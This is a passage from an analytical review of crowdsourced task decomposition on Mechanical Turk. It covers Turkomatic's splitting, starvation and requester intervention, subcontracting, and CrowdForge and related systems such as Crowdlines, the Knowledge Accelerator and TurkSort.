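This may be too harsh on detailed splits. Cutting a job into more parts should make each part smaller, and smaller parts should need fewer further splits. If each split makes six parts, the tree is still sure to end as long as workers split no more than one task in six. So detailed splits are safe if adding parts makes each one easier quickly enough. But separating thinking from writing adds steps to a list without making them easier to hand to a stranger.

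A constant *q* is also unrealistic if workers split well. Suppose they always split the original job into four, split half of those parts, then split a tenth of the parts below that, and then stop. The tree would have about 16 tasks on average and could not grow without limit. This requires workers' answers to the price question to change as the tasks shrink. A restated task doesn't shrink, so workers have as much reason to split it at the sixth level as at the first.

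Restated tasks can also make the tree endless, even if workers solve everything else directly. This would happen if every split of the landmark list included a subtask that amounted to making the list again, and workers always split that subtask. With three parts per split, such a tree would reach 55 tasks after 18 splits.

### Tasks that nobody took

In practice, a decomposition tree can't grow forever, because a worker has to take each HIT. If nobody takes the open HITs, the run stops without a result, which is called starvation. A single untaken subtask can hold up the whole job, because the merge has to wait for it.

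Larger trees are more likely to contain a task that never finds a worker. If each task independently has a 5% chance of this, all the tasks in a tree of 7 will find workers about 70% of the time. This falls to about 42% for a tree of 17 and 6% for a tree of 55. A crowd that splits tasks too much can therefore leave some without workers, even if the tree would eventually have stopped growing by itself.

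Part of the difficulty was that workers could easily miss a lone HIT. In *Task Search in a Human Computation Market*, Chilton, Horton and colleagues (2010) studied how workers looked for tasks on Mechanical Turk, which had around 100,000 HITs available at any time. The site showed ten groups of HITs per page, with the largest first by default. The researchers recorded the first three pages of every sort order about every 30 seconds and used 32 hours of data to find where HITs disappeared fastest. Workers mainly looked at the first page of the newest groups and the first two pages of the largest ones.

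This suited a requester with 17,000 photographs to label, whose group could stay near the top of the default list for a long time. It was much worse for a system like Turkomatic. PDS often cannot post a step until somebody has finished the previous one, so a job may have only one or two HITs open. These would appear far down the list of largest groups, and near the top of the list of newest groups only until other requesters posted.

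Chilton and colleagues measured how much a task's position in the listings affected recruitment by posting the same short survey in several ways. One version paid one cent, was easy to find in many of the sort orders, and attracted 70 workers in five hours. Another paid five cents but was at least 20 pages from either end of every list, and it attracted 58 workers in seven days. They estimated that the easy-to-find version recruited workers about 30 times faster. A third version was easy to find only among the newest tasks, and its recruitment slowed sharply after about an hour, probably because newer postings had pushed it off the early pages.

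Delays like these add up in a task tree. Even if workers write the three passages of the essay's body in parallel, the longest chain has 13 steps, from the first price question to the vote on the final merge. At redundancy 1, each step needs one worker, so the total wait would be just under an hour if workers arrived as often as they did for the easy-to-find survey, and about 38 hours if they arrived as often as they did for the hidden one. Redundancy 3 raises the number of workers needed along the chain from 13 to 23, which would lengthen the wait at the hidden survey's rate to nearly three days. Extra workers therefore make a job slower and more expensive, even if their votes don't improve its quality.

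Turkomatic reposted an open HIT after five days, which would put it back among the newest tasks. But if workers noticed it there for about an hour, the HIT would be hard to find for most of the next five days. Some requesters reposted their tasks automatically to keep them near the top. Workers also told Chilton and colleagues that the site sent them back to the first page whenever they finished a HIT, so someone who had found one of Turkomatic's subtasks deep in the list and was willing to do another might have to search again.

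But poor visibility alone can't easily explain a HIT that stays open for five days. Even the hidden survey attracted a worker about every three hours, and a 20-cent Turkomatic HIT paid four times as much. If nobody took it, some workers had probably seen it and decided against it. A survey about how people search for tasks is easy to understand and quick to finish. A vague subtask, or a merge of several answers that don't fit together, takes much more work, and the requester may reject the result if they had something else in mind. Bad splits can therefore cause starvation as well as derailment. The requester may not find out for days, because they can't tell whether workers are avoiding the HIT or just haven't seen it yet.

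## Repair by requesters, experienced workers and subcontractors

In PDS, workers cannot replace a bad split once it wins the vote, but the requester can. The 2012 version of Turkomatic let requesters reword a subtask, change a split or an answer, or send a step back to the crowd to redo. Such an edit or rejection, made while the job is running, is called an intervention.

### What workers must redo after an edit

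Editing a task can make finished work elsewhere useless, so Turkomatic has workers redo everything below the edited task, any serial subtasks that come after it in the same split, and the merged answers above it.

Suppose workers have finished the essay on truth and lies from the earlier example. The introduction, body and conclusion were marked parallel, and the three passages of the body were marked serial. The requester reads the essay and decides that the passage on justified lies should be about doctors and patients.

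```
Write an essay on truth and lies                        merge again
    Write the introduction                              keep
    Write the body                                      merge again
        Argue that people should always tell the truth  keep
        Argue that some lies are justified              EDITED, do again
        Compare the two arguments                       do again
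    Write the conclusion                                keep
```

At the prices used earlier, with redundancy 3, the two passages cost $0.70 each to redo and the two merges cost $0.65 each. The edit adds $2.70 to an essay that cost $6.20. If the requester had instead changed the instruction for the whole body, workers would have had to split the body and write all three passages again, which would have added $4.10.

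The same edit takes almost no effort if the requester makes it before anyone has written the passage. But the requester has to be watching at the right moment, and the essay could take days. A requester who checks once a day will mostly find mistakes that other workers have already built on.

The rule also relies on the serial and parallel marks, which workers chose. In the example, the conclusion keeps its answer because a worker marked it parallel, even if it still refers to the old argument about lies. Conversely, the rule has workers write the comparison again even if the requester only corrects a spelling mistake in the second passage's instructions.

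### Did intervention rescue the crowd?

Kulkarni and colleagues tested two supervised conditions. In one, five graduate students with experience of Mechanical Turk did the work. Two of their tasks needed no interventions and one needed a single intervention. In the other, ordinary Mechanical Turk workers did the work while a requester monitored them. One task needed three interventions, another needed four, and the requester terminated a third task, which was to create a blog.

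Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that requester intervention improves quality substantially. Two out of three tasks succeeded with intervention, while most of their unsupervised runs had failed, but three tasks are too few to show much. If 40% of jobs would succeed without supervision, which is consistent with most of them failing, at least two out of three would succeed about 35% of the time by chance. If only 20% would succeed, this would still happen about 10% of the time.

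The blog task, which the 2011 paper also lists under requester intervention, does not support the claim either, because the paper counts it as failed. Stopping a hopeless job is not a repair, though it saves the requester money, which is useful when the software has no budget limit.

A bigger problem is that the requester in the crowd condition also wrote the first split, which is called seeding. Seeding affects the work before there is anything to repair, because the first split shapes every later task and a clear one gives workers a model to copy.

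Even without this second benefit, seeding could matter a lot in a small tree. The essay had two splits. If 30% of workers' splits are poor, both would be sound 49% of the time. If the requester writes a sound first split, only the second can go wrong, and the chance that both are sound rises to 70% without any repairs.

To separate the effect of the requester's first split from that of the requester's repairs, the study would have needed some runs in which the requester wrote the split and then left, and others in which the crowd wrote it and the requester only made repairs. The seven interventions show that the requester found things worth changing in the two jobs, but not that either job would have failed without those changes.

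The graduate students' results are better evidence that the workers matter. If 40% of jobs succeeded without help, three out of three would do so only 6% of the time. But these five students differed from the crowd in more than their experience with Mechanical Turk. Students in a research study have reasons to be careful that an anonymous worker earning 20 cents lacks. The group was also small. The essay needs 16 HITs at redundancy 1, even without the votes, so five people would do about three each. Someone who had split a task might then also solve part of it or merge the answers, and would remember what the instructions were supposed to mean.

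The number of interventions is a rough measure. It depends on how much the requester will tolerate, and a changed word counts the same as a rewritten split. It also excludes the time the requester spends reading the tree and finding nothing wrong.

### Why instructions need repair

Kulkarni and colleagues give several reasons why workers and requesters found planning hard. One is that good instructions take care to write, and nobody pays for that care. A requester who later repairs a vague instruction does work that the worker had no reason to do.

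Higher pay for splits would not by itself fix this, because workers would also get it for careless splits. PDS could instead pay a bonus once other workers had finished the subtasks without trouble. That would reward instructions that worked, but the worker who wrote them might wait days for the money and could lose it because of someone else's mistake.

Requesters also cannot state everything they want in advance. A requester who asks for an essay may not know that they want an example about doctors until they have read one about white lies. Some interventions therefore correct workers who made no mistake. Better workers could not prevent these interventions, and a requester who supplies a long brief may still change their mind. Monitoring has an advantage over a fixed plan because the requester can respond to what the crowd produces.

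The third reason is the requester's reputation. Workers blamed the requester for unclear wording that other workers had written, understandably, since HITs on Mechanical Turk appeared under the requester's account. Workers also rated requesters on outside sites such as Turkopticon. A few badly worded subtasks could therefore discourage people from taking the requester's other HITs, including clear ones in the same tree, while the worker who had caused the problem would lose nothing.

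Kulkarni and Hartmann, who worked on Turkomatic, also worked on a controlled test of feedback, a gentler kind of help. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2012), Mechanical Turk workers wrote reviews of six products they owned, for $1.50 in total. One group got no feedback. Workers in a second group checked each of their reviews against a list of features, such as whether it included a personal story or compared the product with others. For a third group, an expert filled in the same checklist and could add comments while the worker was writing the next review. An expert rated the reviews without knowing which group each came from.

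Workers who received expert feedback or assessed their own work wrote better reviews than those who received no feedback, and both groups improved over time. Workers with expert feedback revised more, but Dow and colleagues found no overall difference in quality between the two groups' reviews. The expert assessments took about 60 hours over seven days, whereas self-assessment needed only a checklist.

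This suggests that workers could provide some of what a monitoring requester adds by checking their own splits. They might use the checklist to see whether each subtask names the thing to hand in, whether a stranger could start it without asking a question, and whether it overlaps with another subtask. A worker could spot "acquire a writing utensil" this way before three other people were paid for it. But the reviewers owned the products they wrote about, and a worker who splits an unfamiliar job may tick every box and still leave out something essential. Workers also can't use a checklist to find out what the requester has yet to decide.

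### Giving one worker responsibility for the job

A requester who monitors the tree loses much of the time that Turkomatic was meant to save. One alternative is to pay a worker to look after the job. *Subcontracting Microwork* (Morris, Bigham, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2017) proposes a similar arrangement, in which a primary worker accepts a task from the requester and may bring in secondary workers for some or all of it.

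The proposal describes three models. In real-time assistance, the primary worker gets help during the task, for example through chat or a shared screen. A blind worker could ask somebody to describe an uncaptioned picture instead of abandoning the HIT. In task management, the primary worker hands parts of the job to others, then combines or approves their results. In task improvement, the primary worker edits the task itself by clarifying instructions, fixing the form or changing the subtasks, and secondary workers then do the improved version.

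Task management is the closest to PDS, but it puts one person, the primary worker, in charge of both splitting the task and merging the results. In PDS, the worker who splits the body of the essay can leave before anyone writes it, and somebody else has to make the passages fit together. A primary worker who splits the task badly has to deal with the results. The primary worker can also answer secondary workers' questions, so the instructions don't have to cover every possible misunderstanding.

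Morris and colleagues suggest that primary workers could also carry the reputation risk for work they pass on. Secondary workers might rate them as requesters, while the original requester rates them as workers. This would put the blame for unclear wording on the person who wrote it. They cite Turkomatic's poorly divided tasks as a reason to let workers know who wrote a HIT, since bad reviews could otherwise make it harder for the original requester to recruit people.

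Payment could also change how workers split tasks. One option in the proposal is for primary and secondary workers to divide the wage for the original HIT. Every unnecessary subtask would then cost the primary worker money. Dividing the wage would also limit the size of the tree. If the original fee were $6.20, as in the essay, and nobody would take a subtask for less than five cents, the fee could pay for at most 124 subtasks. PDS has no such limit, because the requester pays for each new subtask.

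Subcontracting can leave little money for the workers at the bottom of the chain. If workers at three successive levels each kept 30% of what they received, those below them would share only 34% of the fee, or $2.13 out of $6.20. Morris and colleagues warn that a primary worker might repost a task unchanged at a much lower wage and keep the difference. They suggest that platforms check for this and let workers report unfair pay. They also worry that secondary workers could end up with even smaller and duller tasks than those already on Mechanical Turk.

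### Would workers hand tasks on?

The evidence for subcontracting comes from two small trials on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 100 workers each opened another requester's HIT and labelled it with its topic, the skills it required and any features that could exclude people with disabilities. This took less than five minutes on average and paid $0.95. Workers reported that 76% of the HITs contained visual material a blind worker could not use and 13% required listening to audio. Everyone finished, but the researchers did not check whether the labels were right. The trial shows that workers will describe problems in somebody else's task when they are paid about $11 an hour. The researchers did not ask them to fix those problems or divide the task differently.

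The second trial is more relevant to PDS. It offered 200 workers a job in three parts: captioning a one-minute video, writing a 100-word response to it, and recording themselves reading the response aloud. Each worker earned a base payment of $0.50, plus a bonus of $0.50, $1 or $2, depending on the group, for every part they did themselves. Workers had to do at least one part but could mark the others for somebody else.

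Most workers (72%) chose to pass on at least one part. While 65% wanted to pass on the recording, only 23% wanted to pass on the written response and 11% the captioning. Of the reasons they gave, 40% concerned their interests, 38% the time the part would take for the money, and 22% a lack of skill or equipment. Some workers had no microphone, and one had a speech impediment.

The size of the bonus had no statistically significant effect on these choices, but each group had only about 67 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Money accounted for 64% of the reasons workers gave for keeping a part, so it mattered to some of them.

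Mechanical Turk could not support delegation, so workers in this trial only told the researchers which parts of the job they would rather not do. They didn't have to find another worker, write instructions, check the result or merge it with their own work, and the researchers had already split the job into three clear parts. The trial therefore shows that many workers would like to give away part of a job, but not that they can describe that part well enough for someone else to do it.

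Tasks that people hand on are often ones that others dislike too. If secondary workers had the same preferences as these 200, about two thirds of them would not want the recording either, and a primary worker would need to ask roughly three people on average to find one who agreed.

### Passing on whole tasks

Other research examines how overloaded workers can hand tasks on. *Efficient Task Sub-Delegation for Crowdsourcing* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that advises each worker when to accept a task and when to pass one to somebody they trust. The task stays whole, so nobody has to split it or merge the results.

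The program keeps track of the work in a worker's queue, *q*, and a second number, *Q*, which grows when tasks are left waiting. It compares their sum with a threshold made up of the worker's eagerness to work, *ρ*, and the average price charged by the people they trust, *φ*. The worker should pass tasks on when

*q* + *Q* > *ρφ*

Suppose *ρ* is 20 and *φ* is $0.50 per unit of effort, so the threshold is 10. A worker with six units in the queue and a *Q* of 3 keeps everything, because the sum is 9. With a *Q* of 5, the sum would be 11, and the program would recommend passing some units on. A worker who can finish two units in the current period would try to pass on the other four. The next person must have a good enough reputation and charge no more than the task already pays.

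Yu and colleagues tested this in a simulation built from data on Epinions, a product review site where users marked whom they trusted. The network had 131,828 users and more than 700,000 trust links. When the workload was high, the program scored over 30% higher than the best existing method on a measure based on the rewards from tasks finished correctly and on time. More than 20% of tasks changed hands at least once. This happened less often as the workload neared the network's full capacity, because fewer people had time to take on more.

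The simulated workers never misunderstood an instruction, so the result is of little use for understanding how to repair splits. It is more relevant to starvation, because passing a task directly to someone with time to do it avoids the wait for a stranger to notice it in a long list. But this depends on workers knowing whom to trust, and Mechanical Turk gave them few ways to find out. Relying on reputation can also overload a small group of reputable workers while others sit idle. *Mitigating Herding in Hierarchical Crowdsourcing Networks* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2016) later added changing prices to the method to prevent this.

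The simulation's method of assigning credit and blame would also need to change if workers split tasks. Everyone in a chain shared responsibility for the result, with the largest share going to the last person, who did the work. That makes sense when workers pass a task on unchanged. But if someone earlier in the chain has turned a request for department chairs into a request for furniture, the last worker may follow the instructions perfectly and still get most of the blame.

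### Starting from an old split

Yang, Xie and Li (2025), in *An Integrated Task Decomposition Framework Considering Knowledge Reuse and Resource Availability*, propose that the crowd should not decide how to split tasks. They argue that unguided workers in Turkomatic create unnecessary subtasks and leave the requester to ensure quality. They also object that earlier systems, including Turkomatic, are workflows in which workers suggest splits and vote, rather than exact algorithms for producing a split. Both points are fair, but their complaint that such systems are tailored to narrow problems like transcription and text correction fits Soylent better than the general-purpose Turkomatic.

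Their method starts with a library of splits from past jobs. Software ranks the past jobs by how similar their descriptions are to the new job's. A project manager picks the closest match and changes its split to suit the new customer. The manager follows general principles, such as working from the top down and making each of the smallest subtasks suitable for one worker.

An algorithm then looks for subtasks to put back together. For each subtask, it finds workers who have done similar jobs before. Two subtasks can form a package for one person if they have at least three suitable workers in common and combining them doesn't disrupt the order of the work. The algorithm tries to produce few packages while keeping related work together. This is almost the reverse of PDS, which checks only whether a task is too large, not whether it has become too small to be worth handing out separately.

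The main test was a brand design job from ZBJ.COM, a Chinese crowdsourcing platform. The library contained ten earlier jobs, and the closest had a similarity score of 0.80 out of a maximum of 1. The project manager's version had 16 subtasks at the lowest level. Four of them, including copyright protection and advertising on vehicles, were new because the old split did not cover what the customer wanted. The algorithm combined the 16 subtasks into 10 to 12 packages, depending on how many past jobs it searched for suitable workers.

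People wrote the original split, another person adapted it, and the algorithm only decided which pieces to group. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method still relies on manual changes, which take time and can introduce errors. Their approach resembles seeding, except that the first split comes from an old job and an experienced manager checks all of it before workers begin.

A second test compared the grouping algorithm with four others. The algorithm had the best ratio of relatedness to number of packages, at 0.998, though the next best scored 0.989. It also produced the most packages, 14.5 on average. Whether a requester should prefer it depends on how much they value closely related packages over having fewer people to coordinate.

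Workers did not carry out the plan in either test, and faults in a split tend to appear at that stage. The brand design case shows that the method can produce a sensible-looking split, but not that this split would lead to better work than one written by a crowd or by the project manager alone.

The cost of a manager also limits which jobs the method suits. The estimated budget for the brand design job was 558,000, presumably in yuan, so a few hours of an experienced person's time would add little to it. But half an hour of a manager's time could cost more than all the workers on a $6.20 essay. A library of old splits might still help with such small jobs if many requesters wanted similar things, because one carefully repaired split could serve hundreds of them.

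## CrowdForge and the outline written by one worker

A requester would have fewer bad splits to repair if workers wrote only one split per job. A team at Carnegie Mellon University presented CrowdForge in 2011. In its simplest form, workers write one split per job, and the requester sets all the other stages in advance.

### Partition, map and reduce

CrowdForge is modelled on MapReduce, a method for spreading a large computation over many machines, and has three kinds of task. In a partition task, a worker divides a job into parts, for example by writing the headings of an article. In a map task, a worker does a small piece of work on one part. In a reduce task, a worker combines several results into one. Smus notes in *CrowdForge* that the transcription business CastingWords used people only for its map tasks. CrowdForge also uses people for partition and reduce tasks, since software at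 the time could not outline an article.

For an encyclopedia-style article, the stages were:

```
partition:  one worker writes a list of headings
for each heading:
    map:    several workers each submit one fact and a link to its source
    reduce: a worker turns the facts into a paragraph
software puts the paragraphs one after another
```

The worker who writes the outline cannot decide that the article needs no outline, or that "History" is too big for one paragraph and needs an outline of its own.

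The researchers acknowledged that CrowdForge did not yet support recursion. A programmer could nest partitions, but had to specify in advance where each one went. The researchers hoped to add a stage, such as a vote, to decide whether a part needed splitting again, much like the price question in PDS.

### Five articles about New York City

Workers wrote five articles about New York City this way. On average, each article took 36 HITs, cost $3.26, covered 5.3 topics and ran to 658 words. One had seven sections: brief history, getting there, basic layout, neighborhoods, getting around, attractions and ethnic diversity. The workers never spoke to each other, Carnegie Mellon University said when it announced the results.

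Most of the HITs were for finding facts. If one worker wrote the outline and one wrote each paragraph, about 30 of the 36 HITs were for fact-finding, or five or six per heading. The researchers separated fact-finding from writing because they thought researching and writing a whole paragraph was too much to ask of one worker on Mechanical Turk. At $3.26 for 36 HITs, the average payment was only nine cents.

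For comparison, the researchers paid eight workers $3.05 each to write a whole article alone, and also used the New York entry from Simple English Wikipedia. Fifteen new workers then rated each article, and each worker saw only one. They scored it from one to five on use of facts, spelling and grammar, structure, and how much they liked it. The researchers averaged these into one score.

| | Articles | Average length | Paid per article | Average rating |
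|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdForge | 5 | 658 words | $3.26 | 4.01 |
| One worker alone | 8 | 393 words | $3.05 | 3.75 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 1 | | | 3.95 |

The CrowdForge articles scored 0.26 points higher than those from individuals. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so the evidence is fairly weak. The CrowdForge articles also varied less in quality, and fewer of them were poor. Their average score was close to that of the Wikipedia entry, but a single entry is little evidence of how CrowdForge would compare with Wikipedia on other subjects.

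Part of the advantage may come from length, because the CrowdForge articles were about two thirds longer. Longer descriptions also got higher ratings in Little and colleagues' photograph experiments. Fact-finding may have helped too, because one of the four scores was for use of facts, and CrowdForge paid about 30 people per article to collect them. The study reasonably compares two ways to spend three dollars, but it cannot separate the effect of the outline from the effect of the fact-finding.

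One of the five articles suffered from a bad outline because the later workers all built on it. That is about the rate to expect if 30% of results are poor, as Bernstein and colleagues estimated.

### Merging outlines instead of voting on them

In the New York study, one worker wrote each outline and nobody checked it. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether more workers could produce a better outline. They asked 20 workers to outline an article about the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. They then drew 20 random sets of three outlines and gave each set to a different worker, who combined them into a new outline. These workers could use anything in their three outlines but could not add anything.

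Other workers compared the original outlines with the merged ones in pairs and chose the one they thought would lead to a better article. They preferred the merged outline 61% of the time. Seven of the 20 originals won 35% of their comparisons or fewer, while no merged outline fell below 35%. The best original won 74% of its comparisons. Three merged outlines did better, and the best of them won 90%.

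Merging should work better than the votes in Turkomatic, where workers favoured the more detailed splits. A worker who merges can take the best headings from each outline and drop the rest, whereas voters have to accept a whole split, including its faults. If each outline has a 30% chance of leaving out the spill cleanup, and the workers' omissions are independent, all three outlines will leave it out less than 3% of the time. Merging also takes more attention than voting, because the worker has to write an outline.

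But merging, like voting, cannot fix a fault that all the originals share. The workers in this experiment could not add headings, so a topic missing from all three outlines was also missing from the merged one.

The experiment doesn't show that merging beats voting, because the researchers did not have anyone vote on the same sets of three outlines. Suppose the workers had just copied the best of their three outlines instead of merging them. The best of three random outlines is better than another random outline about three times out of four. If the people comparing them were right 72% of the time, they would have preferred the copied outline 61% of the time, which is the result the researchers got. A careful vote might have done just as well.

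The scores of the best outlines are also hard to compare. Every comparison was between an original outline and a merged one, so the original that won 74% of the time faced stronger competition than the merged outline that won 90%.

Nobody wrote an article from any of these outlines either, so the workers who compared them had to predict which would turn out better, as Turkomatic's voters did. The CrowdForge researchers took the useful precaution of making workers mark the matching items in the two outlines, so that they had to read both. Turkomatic could have required this of its voters.

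The splits also differed, since Turkomatic's voters chose among instructions for many kinds of job, at any level of the tree, while CrowdForge's workers combined headings for one news article. Workers who prefer detailed splits also do less harm in CrowdForge. Each heading costs about 60 cents (the average cost of an article divided by its number of topics), and an extra heading cannot lead to further splits, whereas an extra subtask in PDS can.

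Merging was also cheap. At nine cents a HIT, two more outlines and a merge would have added 27 cents, or about 8%, to the cost of a New York article. That would have been worth paying to avoid even some of the bad outlines.

Splitting the merge itself into tiny tasks can make it slower and worse. In *Crowdlines*, Luther, Hahn and colleagues (2015) asked 153 Mechanical Turk workers to combine two lists of 25 topics from introductory psychology courses. Some workers saw both lists in full and could group related topics in any order. Others saw one pair of topics at a time and judged whether they were related, for 625 pairs in all. *Crowdlines* compared the results with groupings by two experts, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match. Workers who saw both lists scored 0.46 and 0.48 against the two experts, and those who saw pairs scored 0.39 against both. The first group also took 20 minutes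 on average instead of 27, and 63% of them finished, compared with 16% of the second group.

In a second experiment, workers merged eight course lists in one of two ways. In the linear version, they merged two lists, then added the others one at a time. In the tournament version, they merged the lists in pairs, then merged the results in pairs until one list remained. Both versions required seven merges, but the tournament took about 88 minutes and the linear version 182. The tournament also kept 70% of topics in each round, against 55% for the linear version. If those rates applied equally to every topic, a topic from the first list would have about a 34% chance of remaining after three tournament rounds, but only a 1.5% chance after seven linear rounds.

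Luther and colleagues then had 115 people plan a short psychology course. Those who had a tournament outline chose topics closer to the most common ones in the eight original courses than did people who had a linear outline, the original lists or only a search engine. People with a linear outline did no better than those with only a search engine. University teachers had written the eight lists, so the experiments don't show how well a crowd can merge outlines when some of them are bad.

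### A table of cars

CrowdForge's second case study produced a table to help an imaginary suburban family choose a car. The family drove two children to and from school and took occasional road trips. One worker listed what the family should look for, such as safety and reliability. Another listed cars to consider, such as the Honda Odyssey and the Ford Escape. The software crossed the two lists to make a table, and workers found facts for each cell. Other workers then turned each cell's facts into one sentence.

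The table took 54 HITs and cost $3.70. The researchers could not get any individual to make a similar table, even when they offered more than they had paid the whole group. This job seems to need splitting before anyone on Mechanical Turk will do it. Individuals did not refuse every large task, since they had been willing to write a whole New York article for $3.05.

Neither of the workers who made the lists had to write instructions or think about how the parts would fit together. The requester had already written the rest of the HIT, so "Safety" and "Honda Odyssey" were enough for another worker to start looking. The table needed very little merging, since each sentence had its own cell. The researchers did not have anyone rate the table, so the case shows that a crowd would do the work but not how useful the result was to a car buyer.

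### Turning a scientific paper into news

The third case was much harder. The researchers wanted workers to write a popular article about a paper in *Science* on how social influence affects which songs become popular. They worked with two journalists, one of them Jim Giles. CJR's *Testing the Limits of Crowdsourcing* (2011) describes the plan. Giles wrote general questions in advance, such as whether the method had any shortcomings, and the rest of the process was meant to be hands-off. Workers would find experts, software would email them the questions, and other workers would choose quotes from the replies and put the article together.

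Designing the process took a lot of expert work. The researchers and journalists first decided on the article's parts: an opening, what the scientists did, what they found, quotes from an outside expert and a study author, and what the findings might lead to. They then developed a separate series of steps for each part, and had to try several approaches for some parts.

For the opening, the researchers first gave workers the whole paper and asked for the one thing a general reader most needed to know. This was too much for them. After several attempts, the researchers gave workers only the paper's abstract, with another paper's abstract and a news opening based on it as an example. The example made the task much clearer than instructions could. For the description of the research, workers first picked out the passages about each experiment, and others then summarised one experiment each,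 again with an example to follow.

The final design had 31 subtasks. Workers made 262 contributions for about $100 in total. The $100 paid for the crowd's work, but a requester with a new kind of article would also have to pay somebody to design the steps. Turkomatic was meant to save requesters that design work.

A professional journalist, the *Science* paper's first author, a graduate student and one of the CrowdForge researchers rated 16 openings and 8 research descriptions on a scale from one to seven. The openings scored between 1.25 and 6.25, and the descriptions between 1.8 and 4.4. The journalist was impressed that seven of the first ten openings contained the main news, which took up only one line of the abstract. The paper's author thought the best were not far from what a good newspaper would print but the worst were "pretty bad".

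None of the openings or descriptions mentioned another important finding, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. The paper's author said many professional reporters had missed it too. These ratings were for separate pieces of the article, so they don't measure whether the pieces worked well together. Because the openings varied widely in quality, somebody also has to choose among them, and the researchers suggested leaving that kind of finishing work to a professional editor.

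### Independence and overhead

The CrowdForge researchers said that their approach relied on work that can be divided into small, fairly independent pieces. Not all work can be divided this way. In the science case, a worker still had to read about a whole experiment to summarise it, and the researchers thought a longer or more complicated experiment would have caused more trouble. For jobs that cannot be divided, they suggested using a market with more skilled workers.

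Dividing a job too finely can also cost more than it saves. The researchers gave the example of having workers write separate sentences and then merge them into paragraphs. At nine cents a HIT, the 20-word sentences for a 658-word article would cost about $3 before anyone had checked or combined them, which is nearly the price of a complete New York article.

Even when the pieces are small enough, they may overlap. Workers who each had to find a fact about the same New York neighborhood could not see one another's facts, so several might have sent in the same one. CrowdForge could have shown them the earlier facts, as Turkomatic showed its workers the whole tree, but the researchers pointed out that this would give each worker more to read and might lead people to copy one another's ideas. They did not test whether showing or hiding the earlier facts was better. For the New York articles,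 enough of the facts differed for the method to work.

CrowdForge also requires somebody to know what the parts should be before anyone has done the research. By 2016, Aniket Kittur, who led the CrowdForge team, considered this a serious weakness. In *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016), he objects to systems that "pick an arbitrary structure" and have people fill in the blanks, because this limits the systems to very simple tasks. The Knowledge Accelerator, a later system from his group, had workers gather information first. Software then sorted this information into topics and built the article's structure from them.

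The group tried the Knowledge Accelerator on 11 questions, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain. Paid reviewers rated its articles significantly higher than comparable web pages, except for travel sites. According to Spice, though, an article cost about $100, roughly 30 times as much as a CrowdForge article about New York. The extra cost is easier to justify for a repair question, because somebody who doesn't know the possible causes can't write a sensible outline, whereas most people could list the sections of a city guide without research.

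### How much one familiar split explains

CrowdForge probably did better than Turkomatic largely because it asked workers to split the task only once, and in a familiar way. Anyone who has used a guidebook or an encyclopedia has seen headings like "History" and "Getting around". In Turkomatic, workers wrote "Acquire a writing utensil" as a step, which few people would put in a table of contents. CrowdForge's headings also did not have to explain the next task, because the researchers had written those instructions.

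Limiting workers to one split also gives fewer chances for error than a tree with many splits. It keeps the cost under control too, because the number of HITs depends only on the number of headings and how many facts the requester wants for each.

But the researchers' design must account for some of the success. They separated finding facts from writing, and they chose a kind of article that software could assemble by putting the paragraphs in order. To measure what the workers' outlines added, they would have needed to run the same stages with an outline of their own. The workers' outlines may have added very little for New York, since a requester could have written one outline and used it for all five articles. They would save far more effort for a requester who wanted articles about a hundred different cities, who would design the stages only once but would otherwise have to write a hundred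 outlines.

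## Tasks whose parts depend on each other, from the 8-puzzle to Mobi

CrowdForge's workers could write about a city's history without knowing what others were writing about its buses. In many jobs, though, a choice in one part limits the choices in the others. Researchers at Harvard, MIT and Microsoft worked on this problem. At about the same time, they proposed, independently of Turkomatic, that workers should decide when to split a task.

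In *Crowdsourcing General Computation*, Zhang, Horvitz and colleagues (2011) suggested letting workers either solve a problem completely or split it further, because it may not be clear beforehand how hard the parts will be. The paper, presented at a CHI 2011 workshop, does not cite Turkomatic, which appeared at the same conference. Zhang and colleagues described their systems as ongoing work and gave no measurements.

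### Sort the list or split it

One of these systems, TurkSort, used people to sort lists. Like Little and colleagues' sorting program, it was based on quicksort, but its workers chose what to do with a list instead of only comparing items. They could pick a pivot (the item that the others are compared with), divide the list around one, find the smaller half, or put the whole list in order. The recursion ended for a list when a worker chose to sort it, so the programmer didn't have to set a length at which to stop dividing.

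Workers in PDS answer a similar question, but a worker who says that a task is small enough does not have to do it. In TurkSort, a worker who chose to sort a list had to sort it. That requirement should discourage workers from carelessly calling a task small enough, which left some Turkomatic jobs unsplit. It would not discourage unnecessary splitting, because a worker could do an easy step and leave the rest to others.

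Sorting is also unusually easy to split. The lists always get shorter, the order of the light tiles doesn't depend on the order of the dark ones, and merging only requires putting one sorted list after the other.

The paper's advice system was closer to Turkomatic. Each worker added one step to a list for someone whose loved one had Lou Gehrig's disease. Some steps, such as reading a particular book, were ready to act on, but "research the disease" was too broad. Zhang and colleagues proposed asking workers which steps to split, but had only collected the list so far. CrowdPlan, a system by Edith Law and Haoqi Zhang, gathers steps similarly.

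Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Computational Environment Design* (2012), returned to sorting, this time with software controlling the recursion. Mechanical Turk workers compared grey tiles for one cent per HIT. They chose wrongly 26% of the time when two tiles were one step apart on a 128-step scale, but only 0.3% of the time when the tiles were at least five steps apart. Picking the middle of three tiles, which gives quicksort a good pivot, was harder. Workers got it wrong 15% of the time even when the other two tiles were at least five steps from the middle one.

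Sorting with a bad pivot takes more comparisons but still works, whereas a bad split of an essay can leave out part of it.

Zhang then used these error rates to simulate sorting 20 tiles with a budget of 250 answers. The best plan left an average of 3.45 of the 190 pairs in the wrong order. Under this plan, three people made each comparison in the first two rounds and up to seven did in later rounds, when the remaining tiles were closer together and harder to tell apart.

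### One move per worker

The 8-puzzle is much harder to divide. It has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three board, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. If placing each tile is a separate subtask, the subtasks interfere with each other. Suppose the 1 and the 2 are already in place in the top row. To get the 3 into the corner next to the 2, the player nearly always has to move the 2 out of the way first. A worker assigned to keep the 2 in place would block the worker placing the 3.

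Zhang and colleagues let each worker make just one move in the 8-puzzle, as a simple model of jobs like writing an article or a program in small contributions. Workers who saw only the board could return it to positions that earlier workers had already left. In another version, each worker also saw the previous worker's move and a short explanation of it, then wrote an explanation for the next person.

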